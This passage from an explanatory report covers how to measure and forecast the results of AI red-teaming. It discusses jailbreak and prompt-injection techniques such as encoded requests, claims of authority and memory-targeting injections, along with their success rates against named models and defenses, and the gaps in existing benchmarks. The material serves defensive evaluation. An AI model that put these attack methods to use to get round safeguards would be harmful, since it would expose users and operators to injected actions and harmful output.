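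The estimates were also very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings of the same request.

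They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in current safety testing. OpenAI's simulation of ordinary use estimates how often behaviors occur, but becomes imprecise when they are very rare. A deliberate search can find rare failures, but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. The paper's method estimates these frequencies without access to a model's internals, and was tested on models including two leading commercial ones. So far it has been demonstrated on responses that consume excessive computing resources, not on harmful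 advice.

### When the forecasts fail

Every forecast in this section assumes that future attempts or queries will resemble those in the test, which isn't true when an attacker uses a new technique. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, random character changes defeated SAGE on 3 goals, while encoded requests defeated it on 67. No formula could have predicted the 67 from the character-change data, because those data contain no information about how the model handles encoded requests.

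An attacker who learns from failures causes a similar problem, because p then rises during the attack. Jones and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers or changes in the kinds of queries users send.

Changing the defense also changes p, possibly by different amounts for different goals. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted constants apply only to the attack, model, judge and goals they tested. The effects of some changes are predictable. Biroli used data from one temperature setting to forecast success rates at four others, with much smaller errors than a simpler physical formula gave. No comparable formula exists for a new filter or a retrained model, so testers need new data.

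Account bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose p is 1%, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.05),

or about 17%, whereas unlimited attempts would make success almost certain. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 84%. A forecast for 10,000 attempts is therefore relevant only if an attacker can actually make that many, which depends on how quickly the provider detects attacks and how easily the attacker can open new accounts.

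## How are the working attack paths counted?

A forecast from repeated attempts applies to one technique, but attackers can also switch between techniques. To see how much attackers gain by switching, testers can put results in a table with a row for each goal and a column for each technique. Each cell shows whether the technique achieved the goal within a fixed number of attempts.

The table below does this for five goals, four techniques and three invented defenses, X, Y and Z. A letter in a cell means that the technique achieved the goal against the defense with that letter.

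| | Technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Technique 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | X, Y, Z | Y | Y | Y |
| Goal 2 | X | Z | | |
| Goal 3 | X | | Z | |
| Goal 4 | X | | | Z |
| Goal 5 | | | | |

Each defense fails in 4 of its 20 cells, so the average attack success rate is 20% for all three. Against X, technique 1 achieves four goals and the other techniques achieve none. Against Y, all four techniques achieve only goal 1. Against Z, each technique achieves a different goal. Goal coverage is the share of rows with at least one failure, and technique coverage is the share of columns with at least one failure.

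| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Best single technique | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Goal coverage | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Technique coverage | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Goal coverage after blocking technique 1 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Blocking technique 1 fixes X completely but leaves Y's goal coverage unchanged, because three other techniques still achieve goal 1. Y's developer would do better to train the model to refuse that one request in any wording. For Z, blocking any one technique protects one goal, so the developer needs four repairs.

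X and Z have the same goal coverage. Y and Z have the same technique coverage and the same worst-case score (the score of the best single technique), even though an attacker who tries every technique on every goal achieves one goal against Y and four against Z.

Readers can work all this out only if testers publish the full table. Two techniques that each achieve half of the goals could together achieve anything from 50% to 100% of them. Maple and colleagues point out that papers comparing several versions of an attack usually give a rate for each version but not the overlap between them.

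### Goal coverage and the Variant Sensitivity Measure

Maple and colleagues measured this overlap for two attacks on small open models, using 100 goals from HarmBench. The first attack, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite a request in response to the target's answers. The researchers tested three sets of instructions for the second model, each with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, for nine settings. The other attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a made-up code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They varied how many letters the code changes and how many examples the attack gives, for 36 settings.

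| Attack | Model | Best setting | Mean of settings | Goal coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection learning | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 |

For PAIR, the goal coverage figures combine the three sets of instructions at three rounds. In every row, all the settings together achieved 18 to 33 percentage points more of the goals than the best setting alone. The difference matters most for Llama 3.1 8B, which looks fairly safe at 17%, although all the settings together achieved 43 of the 100 goals against it.

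The last column is the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM), which Maple and colleagues propose as a check on whether a published success rate is typical of an attack:

VSM = (best − mean) / best

This measure is 0 when every setting works equally well and approaches 1 when the best setting works far better than the average. On Mistral-7B, bijection learning's best success rate is 81%, about five times its mean, which gives 0.80. A researcher who saw only the 81% would overestimate how well the attack works at other settings.

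However, the mean depends on which settings the testers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded. Without them, the mean rises to 27% and the VSM falls from 0.80 to 0.66. With only the six settings in the strongest group, the VSM would have been 0.19, with the same best setting and a goal coverage of 95%. PAIR's figures are also affected because its nine settings include different numbers of rounds, and one-round attacks naturally do worse than three-round ones. Among the three-round settings on Mistral-7B, the VSM is only 0.14, so most of the reported 0.43 comes from comparing short attacks with longer ones.

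A VSM also doesn't show how exposed a system is. In the invented example it is 0.75 for X and 0 for both Y and Z, though attackers can achieve four times as many goals against Z as against Y. The measure helps someone decide whether to trust a published rate, but the mean is irrelevant to an attacker who already knows the best setting.

### Variety or repetition?

Maple and colleagues attribute the extra coverage to variety, because different settings break different requests. But a union over 36 settings also includes 36 attempts at each goal, and repetition alone can raise a success rate substantially. In Chouldechova and colleagues' notation, the share of goals that at least one of K attack versions achieves becomes ordinary ASR@K if all K versions are the same. Both quantities generally rise with K, so a high union is not evidence that the versions differ usefully.

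The published PAIR rates allow a rough check. With one round on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the goals. If those successes had fallen on the goals at random, the expected union would be

1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49%.

The measured union was 48%. In all six comparisons (two models, with one, two and three rounds), the union was 1 to 5 points below the figure for random overlap. It should have been above that figure if each set of instructions had specialized in different goals. The results are about what we would expect from three tries that succeed or fail by chance, at goals of somewhat unequal difficulty. They don't rule out some specialization, since differences in difficulty would tend to hide it.

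To separate the two explanations, testers need a control that repeats the best setting 36 times on every goal, so that both methods get the same number of attempts. If the 36 different settings achieve more goals than the 36 repeats, the difference is the gain from variety. For bijection learning on Llama 3.1 8B, the 36 settings together achieved 43% of the goals. Without the control, this could be much better or much worse than plain repetition, which could achieve anything from 17% of the goals, if the same ones always succeed, to nearly 100%, if all are equally difficult.

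As in other repeated tests, the attempts must differ, and both arms need the same judge and a set of goals that was not used to choose the best setting. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR with a single stream of attempts to keep best-of-N effects out of their comparison of settings, but taking the union reintroduces those effects.

The bijection results give another reason to suspect repetition. On all three models, the best setting comes from a group whose code, by the paper's own definition, leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request is not encoded. The six settings in this group differ only in the number of examples, yet on Mistral-7B each achieved 49% to 81% of the goals and together they achieved 95%. Most of the coverage attributed to an encoding attack therefore came from plain-text requests, which makes repeated plain requests an obvious second control.

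Even if repetition explains the entire gain, goal coverage still correctly counts what a persistent attacker achieved. A developer can address repetition by limiting retries or making the safety check's verdict consistent, but if the gain comes from variety, that won't be enough, and the developer has to deal with each technique.

### Which techniques work?

For prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis ran a nearly matched comparison of two search strategies in their program, AutoPI. In a sweep, a language model writes an injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in the taxonomy and then reworks the ones that fail. The other strategy starts from one strong known injection and keeps rewriting it. With 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, the rewriting strategy broke 67% of the scenarios and the sweep broke 43%.

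Variety therefore reduced the attacker's successes in this test. When Damianakis and Psounis combined the sweep with a slightly longer run of rewriting, the total was 70.6%, only 2.4 points more than rewriting alone had achieved. This shows that a much wider range of techniques can add very little goal coverage, though it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the rewritten injections weren't exact repeats.

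The sweep was much better at finding which techniques work: it succeeded with 31 of the 34, compared with 20 for the rewriting strategy. Damianakis and Psounis also ran three adaptive attack programs from other groups. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies, Climbing the Hill trains its attacking model by trial and error, and AutoDojo has a language model revise its injections.

| Attack program | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked | Sub-techniques that worked |
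|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 |
| AutoPI, rewriting | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 35 of 132 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 |

(AutoDojo skips the hardest part of the benchmark, so its overall success rate is not comparable. It covered 21 techniques.)

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep but covered ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. Someone who tested Qwen3.6-35B with that program alone would know the model is easy to break but would have no evidence about 13 of the techniques. The three techniques that never worked for the sweep worked for one of the other programs, so together the programs succeeded with all 34.

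These counts come from the first successful injection in each scenario. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the techniques in each text, and a technique counted if at least two of the three calls found it. The prompts didn't identify which program wrote the text. Because the sweep stopped at the first success, it may have missed techniques it would have reached later. The labeling model's safety filter also blocked some texts, which removed 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the count.

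The sweep was also allowed more attempts in the runs behind the coverage figures, up to 529 per scenario, compared with 100 for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill. After 100 attempts, the sweep had covered 24 techniques, so its lead at that point was much smaller. Matching the number of attempts would also be unfair, because one PIMiner attempt took about 24 times as much computing as one AutoPI attempt. Damianakis and Psounis matched the programs by amount of computing for the success rates in the table, but not for coverage.

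### Checks on AutoPI's lead

Coverage also grows with the number of successes, since each new success may use a new technique. Damianakis and Psounis therefore drew random samples of 98 successes from each program and averaged the number of techniques per sample. The sweep still had the highest average, at 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner, 18.9 for AutoDojo and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill, but its lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

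With very small samples the order reverses, and PIMiner covers more techniques than the sweep. On a second benchmark, IPI Arena, samples of eight successes contained 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for the sweep, because each PIMiner injection there combined about five techniques and each sweep injection fewer than two. PIMiner also leads on AgentDojo with samples of eight, and the sweep overtakes it only at around 60 successes. Coverage in a small sample thus mostly reflects how many techniques an attacker puts into each injection.

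The comparison is also circular, because AutoPI writes its injections from the same taxonomy that the labelers use. It may therefore score well by producing textbook examples of the listed techniques. To check this, Damianakis and Psounis measured diversity without the taxonomy. They replaced the goal in each injection with a placeholder, converted the text to a vector with an encoder (a model that places similar texts close together), and calculated the average distance between injections. On AgentDojo, the sweep scored 0.47, PIMiner 0.45, Climbing the Hill 0.32 and AutoDojo 0.26.

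This supports the claim that the sweep's attacks are more varied than those of the last two programs, but PIMiner's are nearly as varied. The encoder is not fully independent either. It is instructed to represent how a text persuades, not its topic. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which introduced the taxonomy, recommends this encoder partly because its groupings agree with the taxonomy's labels. With a second encoder that had no such instructions, PIMiner came first. The sweep led with both encoders only on the scenarios that the standard AgentDojo injection does not break.

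Against a strong model, all these counts are very small. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques, while Climbing the Hill broke five and covered seven, so one more success could change their order.

Damianakis and Psounis value technique coverage mainly because developers train models on the attacks that testers find. They cite a result from He, Wang and colleagues, who included attacks clustered around two templates when training a model. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it is unknown whether its wider coverage leads to better defenses.

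### How evenly are the successes spread?

Technique coverage counts a technique that worked once the same as one that worked a thousand times. Diversity indices also take account of how evenly the successes are spread. The two most common are normalized entropy and the Gini-Simpson index. If a share pₖ of the successes used technique k, and there are K techniques,

normalized entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

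Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Normalized entropy runs from 0, when all the successes use one technique, to 1, when they are spread evenly across techniques. The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two successes drawn at random (with replacement) use different techniques.

Suppose 20 attacks succeed in a test of four techniques. If each technique accounts for five successes, normalized entropy is 1 and the Gini-Simpson index is 0.75. If one technique accounts for 17 and the others for one each, the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is then (0.138 + 3 × 0.150) / 1.386 = 0.42, and the Gini-Simpson index is 1 − (0.7225 + 3 × 0.0025) = 0.27. Technique coverage is 100% in both cases.

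These indices can't be read as safety scores. If the developer in the second case blocks the dominant technique, three successes remain, one for each of the other techniques. Entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.79 even though the system has become much safer. Each index also has the same value for four evenly spread successes as for 4,000.

A low value can reflect the attacker's habits as much as the system's weaknesses. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) calculated normalized entropy over the kinds of harm its attack program caused, such as unauthorized payments or leaked data. The entropy was 0.90 when Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attacks and 0.59 when the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did. The systems under attack were the same, so the difference comes from the attacking models.

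ASPIRE's main measure is the number of distinct combinations of harm, injection method and place where the injected text was hidden. An attacker with a higher success rate can find fewer combinations. A version of the program that only followed up its initial leads succeeded in 45.5% of its tests but found 24 combinations, while a version that only looked for new ones succeeded in 40% and found 81. The full program, which does both, succeeded in 52.4% and found 96. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their search found 47 vulnerabilities across all six kinds of failure when they required broad coverage, and 44 in only two kinds when they didn't.

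Counting combinations can also change which defense looks best. ASPIRE found 96 combinations with no defense, 89 with Spotlighting, 84 with PIGuard and 78 with MELON. MELON helped most by this count, but attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard on both benchmarks. Neither lead is large, and some of the difference may be chance because the program starts a new search each time. All six of the program's injection methods still worked against every defense, which is a more robust finding.

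### Where does one technique end and the next begin?

Technique coverage depends on how finely a list divides the techniques, so a coverage percentage means little without the list used to calculate it. The same successes by AutoPI's sweep cover 100% of the taxonomy's classes, 91% of its techniques and 59% of its sub-techniques. Climbing the Hill covers 100%, 62% and 29%. The two programs tie on classes, but AutoPI's sweep covers about twice as many sub-techniques.

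Researchers have not agreed on a list of attack techniques. *PIAtlas* compared 44 earlier classifications and found that no two divide attacks the same way. One has 29 techniques, another has five, and a third puts most handwritten attacks in a single category. By the standards of *PIAtlas*, the 36 bijection settings are versions of one or two techniques, so a union over them does not measure coverage of 36 techniques.

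To make the boundaries between classes less arbitrary, *PIAtlas* classifies attacks by which part of the injected text the attacker changes while keeping the request the same. The six classes correspond to the instruction itself, its apparent source, its readability, the reason given for complying, the situation described, and the form of answer demanded. Further rules settle borderline cases. For instance, a claim of authority in ordinary prose and formatting that imitates a trusted source belong to different classes.

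People and programs can apply these rules fairly consistently, though finer lists give less reliable labels in exchange for more detail. On 300 attacks, a language model's labels matched one author's with a score of 0.97 out of 1 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. In the AutoPI paper, a single labeling call scored about 0.88 for sub-techniques.

*PIAtlas* also tested whether a program could find the boundaries without labels. The program grouped 4,663 attack templates by similarity, and the best grouping's agreement with the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and perfect. But the groups largely followed the benchmarks the templates came from, so for now the boundaries are a human convention. Two templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques ended up in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

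Attacks that combine techniques are also hard to count. The typical template in the *PIAtlas* collection uses three techniques, so one success fills three columns of the goals-by-techniques table, though perhaps only one of them was necessary. Testers could give each combination its own column, but 132 sub-techniques make 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three. It would be less work to remove one technique at a time from a successful attack and see when it stops working. Testers would need to try each version several times, because a single failure may be bad luck.

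Even an instruction to use one technique doesn't guarantee that the attack will use it. When AutoPI prompted its language model for a particular sub-technique, the labelers found it in only 73% of the successful injections. Testers who fill in the table from their instructions, without checking the resulting texts, would often credit the wrong column.

### Paths that share a cause

Developers also need to know how many repairs the working paths require. Suppose techniques 2, 3 and 4 in the example of defense Z disguise the request in different ways, and all three work because a filter checks only plain English. One step that restores the plain text before it reaches the filter would block all three. Z's goal coverage would fall from 80% to 20% after this one repair, although four repairs appeared necessary from the table.

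*PIAtlas* adds a new class only if it needs a different kind of defense from the existing classes, among other conditions. For example, the defense against disguised text is a filter that decodes its input first, and the defense against imitated sources is a clearer separation between trusted and untrusted text. 31 working techniques might therefore need only about six kinds of defense. *PIAtlas* proposes these pairings of classes and defenses but did not test whether one defense stops every technique in a class.

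Some repairs apply to all the classes. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B and replayed one in each of 351 scenarios with three defenses that restrict an agent's actions regardless of how the injected text is written. Only 2.6% to 8.3% of the injections succeeded again. The defenses therefore closed most of the known paths, but they reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacks were not adapted to the defenses, so the true exposure is probably higher.

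The most direct way to find shared causes is to apply one repair, rerun the whole table, and note which cells close. The rerun needs newly written attacks for each technique, because a filter that has only memorized the tested texts would close the same cells without fixing the weakness.

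## What can a test say about attacks that were not tried?

An empty cell in a table of goals and techniques means that the technique failed at that goal every time the testers tried it. It might still work once in a thousand attempts. Testers can use these failures to estimate an upper limit on the technique's success rate, but the failures are much weaker evidence about techniques that nobody tried, which have no column in the table.

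### When every attempt fails

Suppose a technique fails in all n attempts at a goal, and each attempt has the same independent probability p of succeeding. The chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest plausible p, testers look for the value that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 100 failed attempts, testers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3%. A two-sided exact interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so it uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 and gives an upper limit of 3.6%. Drug-safety specialists apply the same "rule of three" to side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety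 signals* explains.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the upper limit on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of such prompts would pass this test only 0.5% of the time, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but says little about rare ones.

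Rare failures matter to an attacker who can retry. After n failures in testing, the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success in N attempts of the same kind is 1 − 0.05^(N/n). For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
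| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1% |

Testers can therefore rule out very little if they make only as many attempts as the attacker. These figures are upper limits, and the attacker's true chance of success could be zero.

In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all of them failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the upper limit on each attempt's chance of success would be 0.05%, and an attacker with 1,000 more attempts could still have up to a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. But participants differ in skill and can learn from their failures, so even that limit is doubtful. Willison warns that the result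 is no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### Attempts of the same kind

Benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates, so a model that resists one prompt will probably resist others from the same template. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

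Kaur points out that an expert who runs an adaptive attack of 100 messages, choosing each in light of the last response, has run one trial, not 100. To get a second trial, someone else has to start from the beginning. If five separate campaigns all fail, the upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45%.

A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the attackers are good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If an unsafe model failed on one benchmark prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, testers would need about 4,400 prompts in a row without a failure to get the same evidence. To know how good a campaign is, testers have to run it on a model they know to be unsafe, and few developers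 report doing so.

The limit also applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test. A model whose weaknesses all lie among requests the testers almost never sampled can pass a very large test and still fail on nearly every request an attacker sends. In the SAGE tests in *Depth, Not Breadth*, for example, random character changes broke none of 100 goals on Qwen2.5 7B, so the exact upper limit on the share of goals this attack could break is 3.6%. Encoded requests broke 22 of the same 100 goals.

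### How much of a list did the test try?

Test coverage shows which known techniques a test left out. It differs from technique coverage, which counts the techniques that succeeded. Iyer and colleagues found that three leading benchmarks together cover at most 6 of 24 combinations of target and technique. HarmBench covered four of the six, all concerning harmful answers. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, both covered the other two. None of the three tested attacks that disrupt a service or run up its costs, and three more benchmarks added no new combinations.

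The percentage depends on what the testers count. The same six cells contain about 80% of the 507 attack types on Iyer and colleagues' list, because researchers have mostly studied the attacks that benchmarks already include. The 25% figure is therefore more useful for finding neglected areas.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, made a more detailed check of prompt-injection benchmarks in November 2026. They describe each attack by nine properties with two possible values each:

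| Property | Usual value | Rarer value |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the injected text | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Number of pieces | One | Several |
| Visible to the user | Yes | No |
| Readable without decoding | Yes | No |
| When it takes effect | Always | Only on a condition |
| Aims to change the agent's memory or settings | No | Yes |
| Related to the topic of the user's task | No | Yes |
| What it aims to change | Which actions the agent takes | Only the content of actions or answers |
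| User's own task | Disrupted | Completed |

Nine two-valued properties give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too many for most benchmarks to cover. Chang and colleagues therefore measured pairwise coverage. There are 36 ways to choose two properties, and each choice has four possible pairs of values, which makes 144 pairs. A pair counts as covered if at least one attack in a benchmark has both values.

Nine benchmarks together left 19 of the 144 pairs (13%) untested, including 15 of the 36 pairs (42%) that combine two of the rarer values. These gaps matter because real attacks combine such properties. One documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, was conditional and also targeted the assistant's memory. A benchmark for conditional attacks and another for memory attacks may both leave that combination untested.

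A large benchmark can still be narrow. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 different attacks, but they all belong to just four scenarios. Chang and colleagues labeled the scenarios rather than the individual attacks, so they may have missed some variety within each scenario.

Six well-chosen attacks are enough to include all 144 pairs, but they would leave 506 of the 512 full combinations untested. A test with full pairwise coverage could therefore easily miss a weakness that appears only when three properties occur together.

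To check whether the gaps contain real weaknesses, Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo cases in which every attack on GPT-5.6 Luna failed, even with no added defense. They had a language model rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's topic and aimed only at content. Seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Based on the original 40 failures, the upper limit on the success rate would have been about 7%, which again shows that a clean result is weak evidence about attacks of another kind. But the rewriting also changed what counted as success, and changing a detail in an answer may be easier than making an agent take a forbidden action. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the combination of properties caused the difference.

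### Estimating what is still unseen

Testers can also use the pattern of their successes to estimate how much they have missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they observe will belong to a species they have not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of observations so far whose type has appeared exactly once.

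Suppose 20 attacks succeed, with these techniques:

| Technique | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D, E and F each appear once, so the estimated chance that the next success uses an unseen technique is 3/20, or 15%. A success picked at random from the 20 has a 15% chance of using a technique that doesn't appear among the other 19. If the successes are independent draws, their order doesn't matter, so 15% is also a fair estimate of the chance that the most recent success used a new technique. The chance for the next one is almost the same.

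The estimate doesn't measure how many techniques remain. The 15% could come from one fairly common technique or from hundreds of rare ones. The estimate also applies to successes, not attempts, so if 2% of attempts succeed, the chance that the next attempt succeeds with an unseen technique is only 0.3%. When the true chance is very small, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor even with a lot of data. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) discusses this problem.

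Software testers have used the method for fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each behavior of the software, such as a path through its code, as a species. If no input has exposed a bug yet, the first one to do so will also show a new behavior. The estimated chance of seeing any new behavior is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a bug (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). Böhme tested such estimates on six programs with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs. They cover only behaviors that the fuzzer can reach.

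The method has seen little published use in AI red teaming. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies it to conditions that machine-learning systems on sensors may meet after release, not to attacks. Attack researchers have mostly measured the attacks they found. He and colleagues calculated diversity indices for ASPIRE that describe the spread of known successes, and Wei and colleagues score how far a new attack is from known ones, but neither measure estimates how much remains unseen.

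The closest application, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), is to accidental failures. It estimates the chance that the next session with an AI system will contain a new kind of failure. Developers usually look at results during a test and stop when they seem good enough. This makes ordinary confidence limits too optimistic, because every look is another chance to see a misleadingly good result. The paper derives a limit that stays valid however often developers check it.

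The method was tried on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures a language model had sorted into 538 categories. The chance of a new kind of failure started at about 15%. Confirming that it had fallen below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, drawn at random with repeats allowed. The method treats trivial and catastrophic new failures alike, so it can't put an upper limit on the total harm from failures that developers haven't seen.

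### Why attackers are a harder case

A Good–Turing estimate assumes that future successes will come from the same source as past ones, but red-teaming programs don't sample attackers at random. An estimate based on the successes of Climbing the Hill, which relied almost entirely on claims of authority, might correctly show that this program will seldom find anything new, but it wouldn't measure the risk from an attacker who uses techniques the program missed.

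Combining results from many attackers helps, but attackers invent new techniques. Li and colleagues point out that past draws give no information about the next one if the probabilities can change arbitrarily between draws. Their method works because, with ordinary use held constant, the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as developers see more failures. But the chance of a new kind of successful attack can rise suddenly when someone publishes a new technique.

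New attack techniques appear often. Iyer and colleagues found that about 18% of the attacks reported in recent papers were new to their list, a share that has been fairly stable since a peak of 27% in late 2023. Researchers have a strong incentive to publish something new, so this share is not an estimate of what real attackers will do. But it does show that a complete list can become incomplete within a few months.

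A perfect score on a list of attacks therefore proves nothing about attacks that are not on the list. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a full set of defenses cut the number of successful attacks found by 17 probes from 40 to zero. Even if the probes were a random sample of all attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of attacks that succeed would be 16%. Lists are still useful, because many attackers copy published techniques and an untested technique is a gap that developers can close.

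### Testing beyond the list

Testers can imitate the arrival of a new technique by holding out a whole family of attacks. Developers build the defense without seeing any attack from that family, and testers then use those attacks against it. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between success rates on familiar and held-out families, and asks independent bodies to keep some test sets under controlled access. Holding out only individual prompts makes the test much easier for the defense to pass, because developers may have seen similar prompts while building it.

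The *PIAtlas* taxonomy has six classes, so developers could train six versions of a defense, leaving a different class out of each. Even if every version blocked the class left out of its training, the zero-success limit for six trials would be 39%. That limit also assumes that future families will resemble the existing ones. The underlying model may also have been trained on the held-out attacks, which would make the defense look better than it is. A failure to block a held-out class is more informative, because it shows that the defense depends on training with similar attacks.

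Testers can also keep extending the list of attacks. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a program that generates attacks on personal AI agents with long-term memory. It combines nine kinds of harm with twelve strategies, for 108 pairings, and also varies where and when the attack takes place. The program counts the cases it already has for each combination and directs a language model toward those with few. Attacks in the resulting 330-case benchmark succeeded more often than those in AgentDojo, and most of the agent systems tested failed in more than half of the cases. Automatic generation can fill gaps between known categories for under $0.10 per successful attack, but people still have to notice when a strategy outside the original twelve appears.

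Open competitions bring in attackers who don't share the testers' assumptions. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, for example, people broke scenarios that the search program could not. But organizers still choose the goals and the system, and an attacker with a valuable new technique may keep it secret.

### Guarantees for a restricted attacker

A formal guarantee doesn't depend on a sample of attacks, because it is a proof that a system has some property for every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody has thought of. Developers can get such guarantees for agents by restricting what untrusted text can influence. CaMeL, one such defense, uses one model to plan the agent's actions from the user's request and a separate model to process untrusted data, and it checks the actions against security policies. If the plan contains no payment, an injected instruction can't add one, whatever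 technique the attacker uses.

The guarantee covers only the actions and sources that the policies restrict. Chang and colleagues note that an injection may still change the content of an authorized action, for instance by putting the wrong total in a summary. An attacker may also get in through a source that the system wrongly trusts. If an agent stores a malicious instruction in its memory, the system may later trust that instruction.

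In the test with rewritten attacks, one of 40 succeeded against CaMeL, the fewest for any configuration. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspicious text, let three attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks.

A proof about a design also doesn't cover mistakes in the code. Böhme cites a 2017 case in which an attacker stole $31 million from the Ethereum blockchain platform by exploiting an error in the implementation of a formally verified protocol.

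Formal guarantees are harder to apply to jailbreaks. A program can check whether an agent made a payment, but there is no precise definition of harmful advice that a proof could use. Developers could instead limit which attacks the proof covers, for example by proving that a filter classifies a known harmful request the same way after someone changes up to ten characters. That guarantee would not cover an attacker who rewords the whole request.

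## How reliable are the judges that label outputs harmful?

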